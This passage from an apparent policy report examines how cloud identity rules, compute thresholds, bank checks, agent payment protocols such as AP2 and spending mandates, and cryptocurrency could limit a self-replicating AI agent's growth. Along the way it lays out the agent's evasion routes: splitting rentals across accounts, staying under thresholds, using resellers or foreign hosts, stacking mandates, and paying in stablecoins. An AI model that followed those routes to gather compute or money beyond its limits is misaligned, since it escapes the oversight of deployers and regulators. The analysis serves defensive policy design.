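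Egan and Heim's version of monitoring focuses more on quantity. Providers would look for customers who bought much more computing power than their stated project needed, or used it in ways that didn't fit the project. They would report "high-risk" customers, including those on sanctions lists, to the government. Unclear funding is another possible warning sign, and customers who could not explain where their money came from might lose access. An agent paying from a wallet that nobody has linked to a person could well fall into this group.

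Cutting off service is technically easy. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company can withdraw access at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export. The legal process may be much slower. BIS proposed letting Commerce restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreign persons, or by customers in particular countries, after finding that they used American servers for malicious cyber activity. But providers would not have to act until 180 days after the finding. In that time, an agent that earned enough to double its number of copies every month could grow from one copy to 64.

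The proposal would also require providers to tell Commerce within 15 days about any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would give the customer's identity, the dates of the run, the estimated number of operations and the measures protecting the model's weights. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty would apply when a provider was aware of a high probability that such training was taking place, and deliberately avoiding the facts would be no defence. BIS left the technical definition of a large model to later rules.

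Violating any part of the rule could bring a civil fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could lead to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

### The law in late 2026

Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two executive orders. Order 13984, from January 2021, deals with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Order 14110, from 2023, was the Biden administration's main order on AI and led to the reporting duty for training runs. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, but AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal that March.

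*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a different rule, which took effect in November 2026 and works through controls on exported chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

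A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres count together if they are networked to share work as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold just by dividing one pool of machines between several buildings.

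TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At Sarı's median price, 760 H100s would cost about $2.1 million for 30 days. But the threshold applies to the combined use of the companies concerned at a data centre, so a small Chinese customer could be affected because larger ones rent machines there.

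Under the November rule, exporters have to keep records of the identity checks that foreign data centres carry out on customers. These records must include whether anyone in the countries concerned owns or controls a customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If a data centre can't or won't supply this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that exporters also have to consider their customers' customers. A data centre might rent to a permitted company that then trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models.

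BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. The Remote Access Security Act would give it explicit power over remote access to controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law, and then issued the rule without one.

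IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that even this bill might leave gaps, because the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, as *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* reported in June 2026.

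| Scheme | Status | Whose identity matters | What triggers the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's main proposal | Policy proposal from 2023 | Customers of the largest compute providers | Using about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4 |
| BIS customer identification rule | Proposed in January 2024; still a proposal in March 2025 | Foreign customers of US providers | Opening an account of any size |
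| BIS remote access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Customers of foreign data centres with ties to China, Macau or another embargoed country | Use above 12 million TPP by companies from those places |

Egan and Heim found in 2023 that the draft EU AI Act had no requirements based on computing power, while the UK was considering such measures but wanted to avoid burdening companies. The final EU Act includes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training, but the duties it triggers fall on the model's developer, not the company that rents out the machines.

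None of these measures was designed to limit the size of an agent. The rule now in force would not apply to an agent run by a German or American company, even if it used thousands of chips, unless the company had a parent in a listed country or was acting for a company there.

### Why training thresholds miss agents

Egan and Heim wanted their threshold to cover only a handful of developers, so they suggested starting at the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so any company that reached the threshold could also afford the paperwork. Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for developers at 10²⁶ operations.

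An agent uses far less. Suppose it rents a server with eight GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed on average:

operations per year = 8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 10²³

The agent would take about 1,000 years to reach 10²⁶. Egan and Heim recommend that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so the first warning would come after about 500 years. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of hardware, along with their share of the TPP threshold in the November rule.

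| H100s rented | GPU-hours in 30 days | Operations in a year | Years to reach 10²⁶ | Share of 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 1.3 × 10²² | 7,900 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 5,760 | 10²³ | 1,000 | 1% |
| 800 | 576,000 | 10²⁵ | 10 | 105% |
| 8,000 | 5.76 million | 10²⁶ | 1 | 1,055% |

To reach 10²⁶ operations within a year, an agent would need about 1,000 eight-GPU servers, which would cost roughly $270 million. At 50 copies per server, as in the earlier example of a shared server, that would be 50,000 copies. A threshold chosen to identify developers of new models would therefore let an agent run tens of thousands of copies before anyone checked who was behind it.

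The reporting duty in the BIS proposal would not count these operations, because it covers only training, in which a model learns from data. An agent that runs a finished model is doing inference, so the provider would have nothing to report however many machines the agent used. Egan and Heim also leave inference out of their scheme, though they suggest that governments might one day oversee it in a similar way.

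Lowering the threshold enough to catch an agent that needs eight GPUs would also catch many ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below their threshold or well above it. Developers of the largest models also tend to order thousands of GPUs in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so providers already know about them. An agent that needs eight GPUs looks like thousands of other customers and may never speak to a salesperson.

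### Checks that could catch an agent

Providers could check every account, whatever its size. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all cloud customers and a full investigation of those who use the most computing power. The BIS identity programme also has no minimum size, so it would apply to a foreign deployer who rented a single GPU. It would do much less about American deployers, because the provider could stop checking once it had established that everyone involved was a US person.

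A universal identity check would mainly affect deployers who hide, since those who operate openly would pass it. If the deployer has disappeared, a live check of the account holder might end the rental, but an automated email asking to confirm the customer's details would achieve little, because anyone could answer it, including the agent. BIS proposed "periodic" verification but set no interval, so an abandoned agent might run for years before the next check.

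Another option is a threshold measured in GPU-hours, which cloud companies already record for billing. A limit of 5,000 GPU-hours in 30 days would identify a customer who ran an eight-GPU server continuously, but not one who ran six single H100s. A provider could apply it without looking at what the machines were doing.

Customers can stay below a public threshold by splitting their activity. Egan and Heim recount that when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers divided their money between accounts or days. Congress later made this a crime. Egan and Heim expect cloud providers to check whether several accounts belong to the same customer, which many probably do already to enforce their own terms.

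Splitting a rental across accounts would be harder for large models, because each running copy of a trillion-parameter model needs the memory of several linked data-centre GPUs. A controller could put each copy in a separate account, but could not easily divide one copy between eight accounts with one GPU each. For large models, limiting how many linked GPUs an unverified customer could hold at one time would therefore be more useful than limiting monthly hours, which a controller could spread over several accounts. A limit on linked GPUs would not restrict the use of a 27-billion-parameter model, which fits on one GPU.

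Providers could also look for signs that software is opening accounts and renting machines by itself. Several new accounts might share a wallet or network address, or start the same software within minutes of each other. An agent that spends its income on more copies of itself might grow steadily, with each new machine starting soon after a payment. But many legitimate companies also use software to rent extra machines when demand rises and release them when it falls. Automation alone is therefore weak evidence, and a provider that closed accounts because of it would lose good customers.

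Providers would do better to treat these signs as a reason to ask for identification. The BIS proposal offers a partial model in its "red flags", which it defines as possible signs of malicious cyber activity, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Providers could respond to a red flag by watching the account, contacting the customer, accepting only trusted methods of payment, or suspending service. But an agent that does lawful freelance work and keeps renting more servers would raise no such flag, so a rule meant to limit its growth would need a broader definition.

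BIS also proposed to exempt providers from the identity programme if they had a good enough system for detecting abuse. That could be a sensible exchange if the aim is to stop hackers. But if the aim is to limit agents, the exemption would remove the customer identity check and leave only abuse detection, which an obedient but fast-growing agent would never trigger.

Customers who use several providers are harder to recognise because each provider sees only its own dealings with them. Egan and Heim suggest that providers exchange information, though American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. They mention private set intersection, which lets two providers find shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. It would work only if both had collected matching details. A controller who used a different company and wallet with each provider might not be matched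 unless both providers had also recorded the same beneficial owner.

### Resellers, marketplaces and hosted models

Egan and Heim expect their scheme to affect only a few large providers, and name Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle. These companies have the staff to do the checks, but an agent has little reason to rent from them when small clouds and marketplaces are often much cheaper.

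Each layer of resale adds another company that has to check its customers properly. The original provider can see how much capacity a reseller uses, but may be unable to tell whether one customer is using it or 500. It would usually learn of a problem only after a complaint or an investigation. Cutting off a large reseller would lose the provider a lot of business and interrupt service for the reseller's honest customers. The BIS proposal would make providers act on evidence that a reseller's checks are failing, but it gives them little commercial reason to look for that evidence.

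GPU marketplaces match people who own machines with people who want to rent them. The BIS definition of a provider covers any US person who offers computing infrastructure and, read literally, could include someone who rents out a gaming computer at night. That person would need a written identification programme and have to certify it to Commerce every year. Putting the duty on the marketplace would be more practical, because it already manages accounts and takes payments.

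In a decentralised network, software matches renters with machines and handles payment, usually in cryptocurrency, and there may be no company in charge. A government could still regulate the owners of the machines, or any business whose website people use to reach the network, but it would have many more parties to deal with. A network of home computers can easily offer single gaming cards for small models. Computing power for large models is somewhat easier to regulate, because they run best on GPUs with very fast connections between them, which are mostly in professional data centres with an identifiable owner.

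Some hosting companies sell the output of a model instead of renting out the machine it runs on. The customer sends text and pays for the reply. The BIS proposal covers services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", so a host that offers a fixed list of open models would probably fall outside it. If so, an agent could use a trillion-parameter model without going through the proposed identity check.

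An agent that uses a hosted model would still need somewhere to run the much smaller program that sends requests to the model and uses the tools. The BIS proposal would cover a small rented server used this way, but not a computer in the deployer's home. A rule aimed at agents would therefore have to cover hosted models as well as machines.

Companies that host open models may be better placed than machine rental companies to notice an agent. They process its requests and can count them, and if their privacy terms allow it, they can check the content for signs of fraud or attempts to open accounts. A company that rents out a whole server normally can't see any of this. But a host has no more reason than any other seller to turn away a paying customer, and the agent can move to a competitor that offers the same model.

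### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

In response to the privacy objection, Egan and Heim say their scheme relies mostly on information cloud companies already have. Bills show how many hours a customer used and on which chips, so the provider doesn't need to read the customer's code or data. Some providers deliberately prevent themselves from doing so by using "confidential computing", which hides a customer's data even from the machine's owner. Egan and Heim would keep such protections and look for indirect signs instead, such as how the GPUs are connected.

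That answer is convincing for a scheme that covers a few large AI developers, who give up little privacy by naming their directors, but less convincing for a check on everyone. Providers would hold names, home addresses, payment details and access logs for huge numbers of people, including journalists and dissidents who may have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. BIS proposed limits on access to the records and suggested encryption, but a stolen database could still expose people who had done nothing wrong. Providers could reduce the risk by asking for documents only when a customer wanted several data-centre GPUs or showed signs of being an expanding agent.

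Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They argue that identity checks by cloud providers would cost much less because only a few large companies would have to carry them out. But if the threshold were lowered enough to catch agents, small providers would have to do the checks too. A firm with 50 customers would need to write a compliance programme, train staff and report every year, much like a firm with 50,000.

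The BIS proposal tries to reduce this burden. Providers could match their programmes to their size and risks, resellers could adopt the original provider's programme by agreement, and an industry consortium would offer tools and advice to smaller companies. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, asked for further relief, including permission to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. Self-certification takes little effort and may be good enough for honest customers. A deployer who is hiding could lie, although a false statement might make a later prosecution easier.

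Egan and Heim take the third objection, that customers will move abroad, more seriously. They concede that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may go to countries with weaker rules. The chip trade now provides some evidence for this. As US controls on sales to China tightened, demand for chips rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing power back to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Smuggling may explain part of the increase, so the increase isn't an exact measure of how much business moved because of the rules.

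An agent could probably move more easily than those companies did. They needed enough chips to justify new data centres, while an agent needs one server in an existing data centre. It can compare suppliers in several countries and has no office or staff to relocate.

Egan and Heim reply that the United States can use its control over chip exports to persuade other countries to adopt similar checks. They also propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fail to meet them. The November rule is an early test of the first idea, because its obligations still apply when the chips are in data centres abroad. According to NDTV Profit, Nvidia responded to the prospect of tighter controls by refusing to sell to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. This suggests that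 a government can influence foreign data centres through the company that supplies them. But Nvidia's condition concerns a data centre's largest customers, so an agent renting one server would be too small to affect it.

Rules may also have little effect until regulators enforce them. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Cloud regulators would have the added problem of knowing far less than a provider does about how its machines are used.

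A foreign host that ignores all these rules still needs a way to receive payment. If it accepts only cards or bank transfers, an agent that avoided an identity check at the data centre will still face a bank's identity check when it pays.

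## Bank accounts, cards and spending limits

Software can't open a bank account in its own name because banking rules require the customer to be a person or a legal entity, such as a company. In the US, for example, banks must obtain an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. A language model could fill in the form, but it has no birth date or taxpayer number of its own. An agent therefore has to use a bank through a person or company, and the bank checks that customer's identity instead of the agent's.

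### From application to frozen account

The bank first compares the applicant's details with a passport, a credit file or some other record. A deployer who opens an account under their own name and lets an agent run it passes this check honestly. Someone who lends their name to a hidden deployer may also pass, because they are presenting their own genuine passport.

When a company applies for an account, a US bank identifies its beneficial owners by recording everyone who owns at least 25%, plus one person with significant control over the company. As with cloud providers, the bank can have a real person on file and no sign that an agent makes the decisions. Companies created to hold an agent's assets raise the same problem.

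The bank then rates the risk that the customer will use the account for crime. It considers the customer's line of business, the countries involved and the payments the customer expects to make and receive. The rating determines how closely the bank watches the account. A freelancer who expects to receive $4,000 a month from clients will probably get a low rating, and banks don't usually ask whether software will do the work.

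Once the account is open, the bank's software compares its activity with what the customer predicted and with known patterns of fraud. An agent that earned a steady $4,000 a month might never trigger an alert. If its income doubled every month and reached $32,000 after three months, an analyst would probably ask the account holder to explain. That would be a real obstacle for an agent without an operator. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) add in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, that fraud models built on human habits become ineffective when agents make the payments. Banks may therefore miss some agents and raise false alarms about ordinary customers who use one.

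If the explanation doesn't satisfy the bank, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious-activity report. US banks generally have 30 days to file after detecting the activity, and they are not allowed to tell the customer. The report is not an accusation, and the account often stays open. US banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, too many for most to receive much individual attention.

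A freeze is much more disruptive. It may follow a court order or a match with a sanctions list, and banks' contracts usually let them restrict an account while they investigate. In the UK, a bank that suspects money laundering can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making a payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and if it does, the bank holds the money for up to another 31 days.

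Even a short freeze could stop an agent with small savings. The freelance agent in the earlier example spent $3,422 in a month and had $578 left, enough for about five more days. If it kept all its money in one bank and paid its rent in advance, a week's freeze would shut it down without anyone having to find its server.

### One purchase through AP2

An agent doesn't need its own account if someone lets it spend their money. The simplest way is to give it a card number, but then little restrains it apart from the card's limit and the bank's fraud checks. Payment companies have started to offer more controlled methods. Davidovic and Tourpe describe one from Stripe, in which an agent uses a customer's approved payment method without seeing the card details.

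Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure login. The protocol is built around mandates, which are signed records of what a person has allowed an agent to buy, up to what amount and until when. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses a running example in which an agent buys limited-edition sneakers for $199.

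The agent first drafts two "open" mandates, which set conditions for a purchase it has not yet found. The checkout mandate allows one pair of the sneakers from one named shop. The payment mandate lets that shop receive up to $200 and expires after an hour. The user reads both on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's matching private key.

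The user no longer needs to be present. The agent fills a shopping cart, and the shop sends back a signed checkout showing the item and the price. The agent then prepares two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase and signs them with its own key. Both include a hash of the shop's checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the item or the price.

The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's payment details. The provider checks that $199 is within the $200 limit and that the shop is on the list, then returns a payment token for the purchase. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the cart meets the user's conditions. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and requests the money from the bank that issued the card.

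When the payment goes through, the processor sends a signed receipt to the agent, the credential provider and, where relevant, the card network. The shop signs a separate receipt for the order. If the price had risen to $205, the credential provider would have refused and returned an error. A company that can't tell whether a purchase meets the user's conditions can ask the user to approve it directly.

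AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires every check to run in ordinary, predictable code. This is useful for agents that run on open-weight models, because another company's software enforces a spending limit (such as $200), which retraining the model doesn't remove.

The mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence if the user disputes the purchase, though the protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss. PayPal says that real-world parties such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer are accountable under AP2, not the agent.

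### The card networks' schemes

Visa puts more emphasis on who the agent is. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, agents must be vetted before they join Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme, and each approved agent gets its own key for signing requests to a shop's website. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes the signature as a way for merchants to tell approved agents from malicious bots. Visa tells developers that the programme also includes purchase instructions approved by the consumer, controls within the card network and tokens that replace the card number.

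Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly. Davidovic and Tourpe classify both networks' systems as "Know Your Agent" schemes that combine registration, cryptographic signatures and network tokens. The table compares them with AP2.

| Scheme | What is signed | Who enforces the limit | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's conditions, the shop's checkout and the agent's final purchase | The credential provider and sometimes the card network; the shop checks the items | The mandate expires, or the user has the card blocked |
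| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The agent's requests to the shop | Visa's network and the card issuer | The issuer or network cancels the token, or Visa withdraws the agent's approval |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agent's credentials and requests | Mastercard's network and the card issuer | The issuer or network cancels the token, or Mastercard ends the registration |

Cancelling a token cuts off the agent without forcing the user to replace the card. AP2 relies more on expiry, recommending that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. AP2's *Agent Authorization* includes no step for withdrawing a mandate early. This omission hardly matters for a mandate that lasts an hour, as in the sneaker example, but it could be a serious weakness for one that lasts a year.

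All three schemes are optional. An agent that has an ordinary card number can type it into a checkout form as a person would, and the shop may never learn that it dealt with software. The schemes will therefore be most useful to users who want to control their own agents. A deployer who wants no limit can ignore them until shops or banks start refusing agents that don't use them.

### Broad permission and single payments

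Most payment law assumes that the account holder, or someone legally entitled to act for them, has authorised each payment. Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on some topic as soon as any platform has it, at the best price. The buyer has given broad permission but has not chosen the shop, the book, the price or the day. Davidovic and Tourpe call the difference between this permission and an instruction for one transaction the "instruction gap".

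They predict that this will leave account holders with unexpected payments, payment companies with disputes, and payment systems under operational strain. They consider the gap a market failure that could justify government intervention, because users lack information about, and control over, what their agents are doing. Existing rules are also hard to apply when an agent misunderstands its task and sends money to the wrong place. The user may call the payment unauthorised, while the bank may argue that the user was negligent to delegate it.

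A mandate only partly closes the gap. The sneaker mandate leaves the agent almost no choice because it specifies the item and the shop. An open-ended agent would need a much broader one, such as permission to buy whatever helps the business. A signature on that mandate would prove that the user agreed to the arrangement, but it would be little evidence of whether they wanted a particular purchase.

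Davidovic and Tourpe, whose views are not necessarily the IMF's, suggest that people should approve high-value or high-risk payments. They also want several ways to interrupt an agent at different points in the payment system, partly because a single kill switch could fail or give attackers a target. Human approval would catch an agent's mistakes and also slow it down, since a person can review only so many payments a day. But an agent could avoid most reviews by making small purchases, so the approval threshold needs to be combined with a limit on total spending.

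### An agent with $50 a purchase and $500 a month

Suppose a deployer lets an agent spend up to $50 on each purchase and $500 a month. The constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can express most of this. An amount range sets the $50 maximum, a budget sets the $500 total, and a recurrence rule lets the agent use the mandate more than once. But the budget doesn't reset each month, so the deployer would have to sign a new mandate every month and make the old one expire.

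Spending limits also need clear units. AP2 defines the maximum purchase as a whole number of cents, but its own example uses 100.50. If one company wrote 5000 to mean $50 and another read it as dollars, the agent could spend $5,000 in one purchase.

The table follows the agent through one month, assuming that everyone agrees on the units.

| What the agent tries to do | Cost | Total spent under the mandate | Result |
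|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for server hosting | $45 | $45 | Approved |
| Buy a software package | $120 | $45 | Refused, because it costs more than $50 |
| Buy the same software as four modules | 4 × $30 | $165 | Approved |
| Add credit to a GPU rental account six times | 6 × $50 | $465 | Approved |
| Buy an advertisement | $40 | $465 | Refused, because the total would reach $505 |
| Buy a smaller advertisement | $35 | $500 | Approved |
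| Open four free trial accounts | $0 | $500 | No payment to check |
| Rent an H100 for 30 days with money held elsewhere | $2,822 | $500 | The credential provider never sees the payment |

The limit works well against mistakes and theft. If the agent got stuck in a loop and kept ordering the same $50 item, the credential provider would stop it after ten orders. Someone who stole the agent's key could take no more than $500 through this mandate.

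It also restricts growth while the agent has no other money. At the median rental prices used earlier, $500 would rent an RTX 4090 for 30 days, with $154 left over, but an H100 for only about 128 hours. The $50 limit per purchase adds little further restriction, because rental companies commonly sell computing time by the hour and let customers add credit in small amounts.

Payment companies could look for large purchases split into small payments. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) proposes blocking an agent that makes three or more payments within an hour at over 85% of its limit. With a limit of $50, the rule would count payments above $42.50. It would catch the six GPU payments if the agent made them within an hour, but not if it made one every few days. It might also block an honest agent that paid $50 at a time because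 its limit left it no other way to buy what it needed.

The limit doesn't cover income that the agent receives and spends elsewhere. If the limit were $500 a month and clients paid the agent another $4,000 into a different account, it could spend $4,500 a month, and the credential provider would see only $500 of that, or 11%. The limit also doesn't stop the agent from saving, because it applies only to monthly spending from one source of money. A resource cap would apply to the agent's total holdings across all sources.

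Several mandates can add up in the same way. AP2 checks the total spent under each mandate separately, so a deployer who signed ten could let the agent spend $5,000 a month. Sharif proposes a daily limit on the combined spending of all agents belonging to the same developer, but does not set an amount. This would stop a developer from multiplying the allowance by registering more agents, unless the developer could register under several names. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards and has not adopted it.

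Its limits are also far too high to restrain a growing agent. An agent earns higher limits through good behaviour and time, up to $200,000 a day, and the minimum waiting periods between levels total only 51 days. At the median price, $200,000 a day would rent about 2,100 H100s. Because the scheme raises the limits of agents that prove trustworthy, it would tend to stop restraining lawful, competent, open-ended agents, which are also the agents that identity checks restrain least.

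Prices can also be a poor guide to what a purchase lets an agent do. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent that has permission to spend $20 on a computer that can only read data. The payment, order and delivery receipt are all valid, but the machine comes with an administrator's password and access to outside networks. In another example, an agent signs up for four free workers when its user wanted at most one. A refund can create a similar problem if the agent keeps a working password.

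Zhu and Wang propose holding each new resource in quarantine until software has checked what powers it gives the agent. In tests on cases they wrote themselves, the system accepted all 20 safe sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The method works only if the agent can't bypass the checking software to reach the resource. A deployer could set this up, but a payment company would struggle to impose it on an agent that runs on someone else's machine.

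### How banks helped to cut off spammers

The most encouraging evidence for payments as a control point comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam sales from the advertising email to the bank. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, concentrated on sellers of medicines, imitation luxury goods and software, and tried to place 120 orders. The card system authorised 76 orders and 56 payments settled, which let the researchers identify the banks that received money for the sellers.

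Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. The sellers used many more domain names and servers, which they could replace quickly and cheaply. Arranging a new bank could take days or weeks, and the bank would want to examine the business first. The researchers therefore suggested that card-issuing banks in Western countries refuse certain online payments to the few banks that served spammers.

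In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed sellers of counterfeit medicines and software for two years while brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. The networks pressed the sellers' banks, which closed the accounts. Persistent complaints did serious damage, especially to software sellers, some of which stopped taking cards or went out of business. Others found new banks and began to screen their customers for investigators, so the brand owners had to keep buying and complaining.

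In these cases, the researchers and brand owners knew that a payment was for counterfeit goods because they had ordered the goods themselves. Banks looking for money laundering seldom have such direct evidence and must infer a crime from the pattern of payments.

### What financial monitoring misses

By available estimates, authorities recover very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered criminal money worldwide, and probably around 0.2%. In *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016), Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that EU authorities froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. Pol (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?*, estimated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and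 costs businesses over a hundred times what governments recover.

Nobody can measure total criminal income directly, so these percentages are rough. They also leave out convictions that relied on bank records and crimes that people never attempted because the money would have been too hard to move. Although the three estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, they all suggest that banks and the authorities miss nearly all criminal money. Banks and the authorities would probably do no better at finding agents that obey the law.

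A spending limit avoids this problem because it applies the same maximum to every payment under the mandate, so the payment company doesn't have to decide whether a customer is suspicious. The weak results of financial monitoring are therefore a reason to doubt that banks could find hidden agents, but a much weaker reason to doubt limits that apply to everyone who uses an agent scheme.

### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

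Monitoring also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10 million customers front for agents that the authorities want to stop. A test that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 fronts and about 10,000 innocent customers. The bank would have to investigate about 111 innocent people for every front it found, or close every flagged account.

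Banks often find it cheaper to close a suspicious account than to investigate it. A small customer may earn the bank a few hundred dollars a year, less than the cost of a careful investigation and far less than a fine. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Many of these closures may have been justified. But a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers, unusual requests for documents or closed accounts.

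Operation Choke Point turned this problem into a political dispute. The operation, which began in 2013, was a US Department of Justice investigation of banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants. Its reasoning was much the same as that behind the campaign against spam. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had already published a list of business types that it associated with higher risk. The list included payday lenders and firearms sellers, both of which could operate legally. Businesses in these industries complained that banks were closing their accounts to avoid trouble with the government.

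In a 2014 report, a House of Representatives committee accused the Department of Justice of trying to force lawful payday lenders out of business. The department's internal ethics office later found that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders. Both may have been partly right, because a bank that receives a subpoena about one payday lender has reason to drop the others even if nobody tells it to. The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014, and the Department of Justice declared the operation over in 2017.

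Regulators could easily repeat this with agents. If they described accounts run by software as high risk, banks might drop small businesses that use an agent to pay invoices, along with the few customers whose agents were growing without limit. An August 2025 executive order also directed US regulators to stop citing risks to a bank's reputation to discourage it from serving lawful customers. That would make it harder to use informal pressure against a deployer who has broken no law. A published limit with a right of appeal would be easier to defend, and customers would know how to stay within it.

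### How an agent differs from a spammer

Researchers found that spammers could replace servers and websites more easily than bank accounts. An agent that sells to the public has the same weakness, because it can replace a server or website within hours but needs a human to open another bank account. Investigators could buy something from the agent, see which bank or marketplace received the money, and ask that company to close the account. If several copies of the agent used the same account, they would all lose that source of income.

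But they would need grounds for a complaint. Counterfeit sellers broke the card networks' rules, and brand owners were willing to pay for test purchases to catch them. An open-ended agent that does honest freelance work breaks no such rule, and its customers are satisfied. A test purchase would not reveal how many copies of the agent existed, or even that the seller was software.

An agent is also much harder to find when it spends money than when it receives it. The spam study traced the banks that collected money for sellers, and a few banks had specialised in that business. An agent paying to rent computing power looks like any other cardholder, and thousands of banks issue cards. Investigators could instead put pressure on the companies that sell computing power, since there are fewer of them than card-issuing banks. But most of their customers are legitimate, and the companies would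 have to decide which ones to refuse.

Spammers needed cards because they sold to ordinary consumers, who had few other convenient ways to pay a stranger online. When the card networks closed a seller's account, most of its customers could not switch to another form of payment. An agent buying computing power, however, can choose suppliers by the payments they accept, and some already take stablecoins.

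## Cryptocurrency wallets and stablecoins

An AI agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet without a passport or a company's permission. It can then use the wallet to hold stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to keep each one worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. An agent that sells its work for stablecoins and spends them on computing power might never deal with a bank. But other companies handle the money, and some can refuse or freeze it.

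### Why a wallet needs no identity

A wallet starts with a secret key, usually a random 256-bit number. Software uses the key to calculate an address to which other people can send money, and it is practically impossible to work out the key from the address. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so two people will almost certainly never pick the same one, and no central office has to issue them. An ordinary laptop can create a wallet in a fraction of a second, even without an internet connection.

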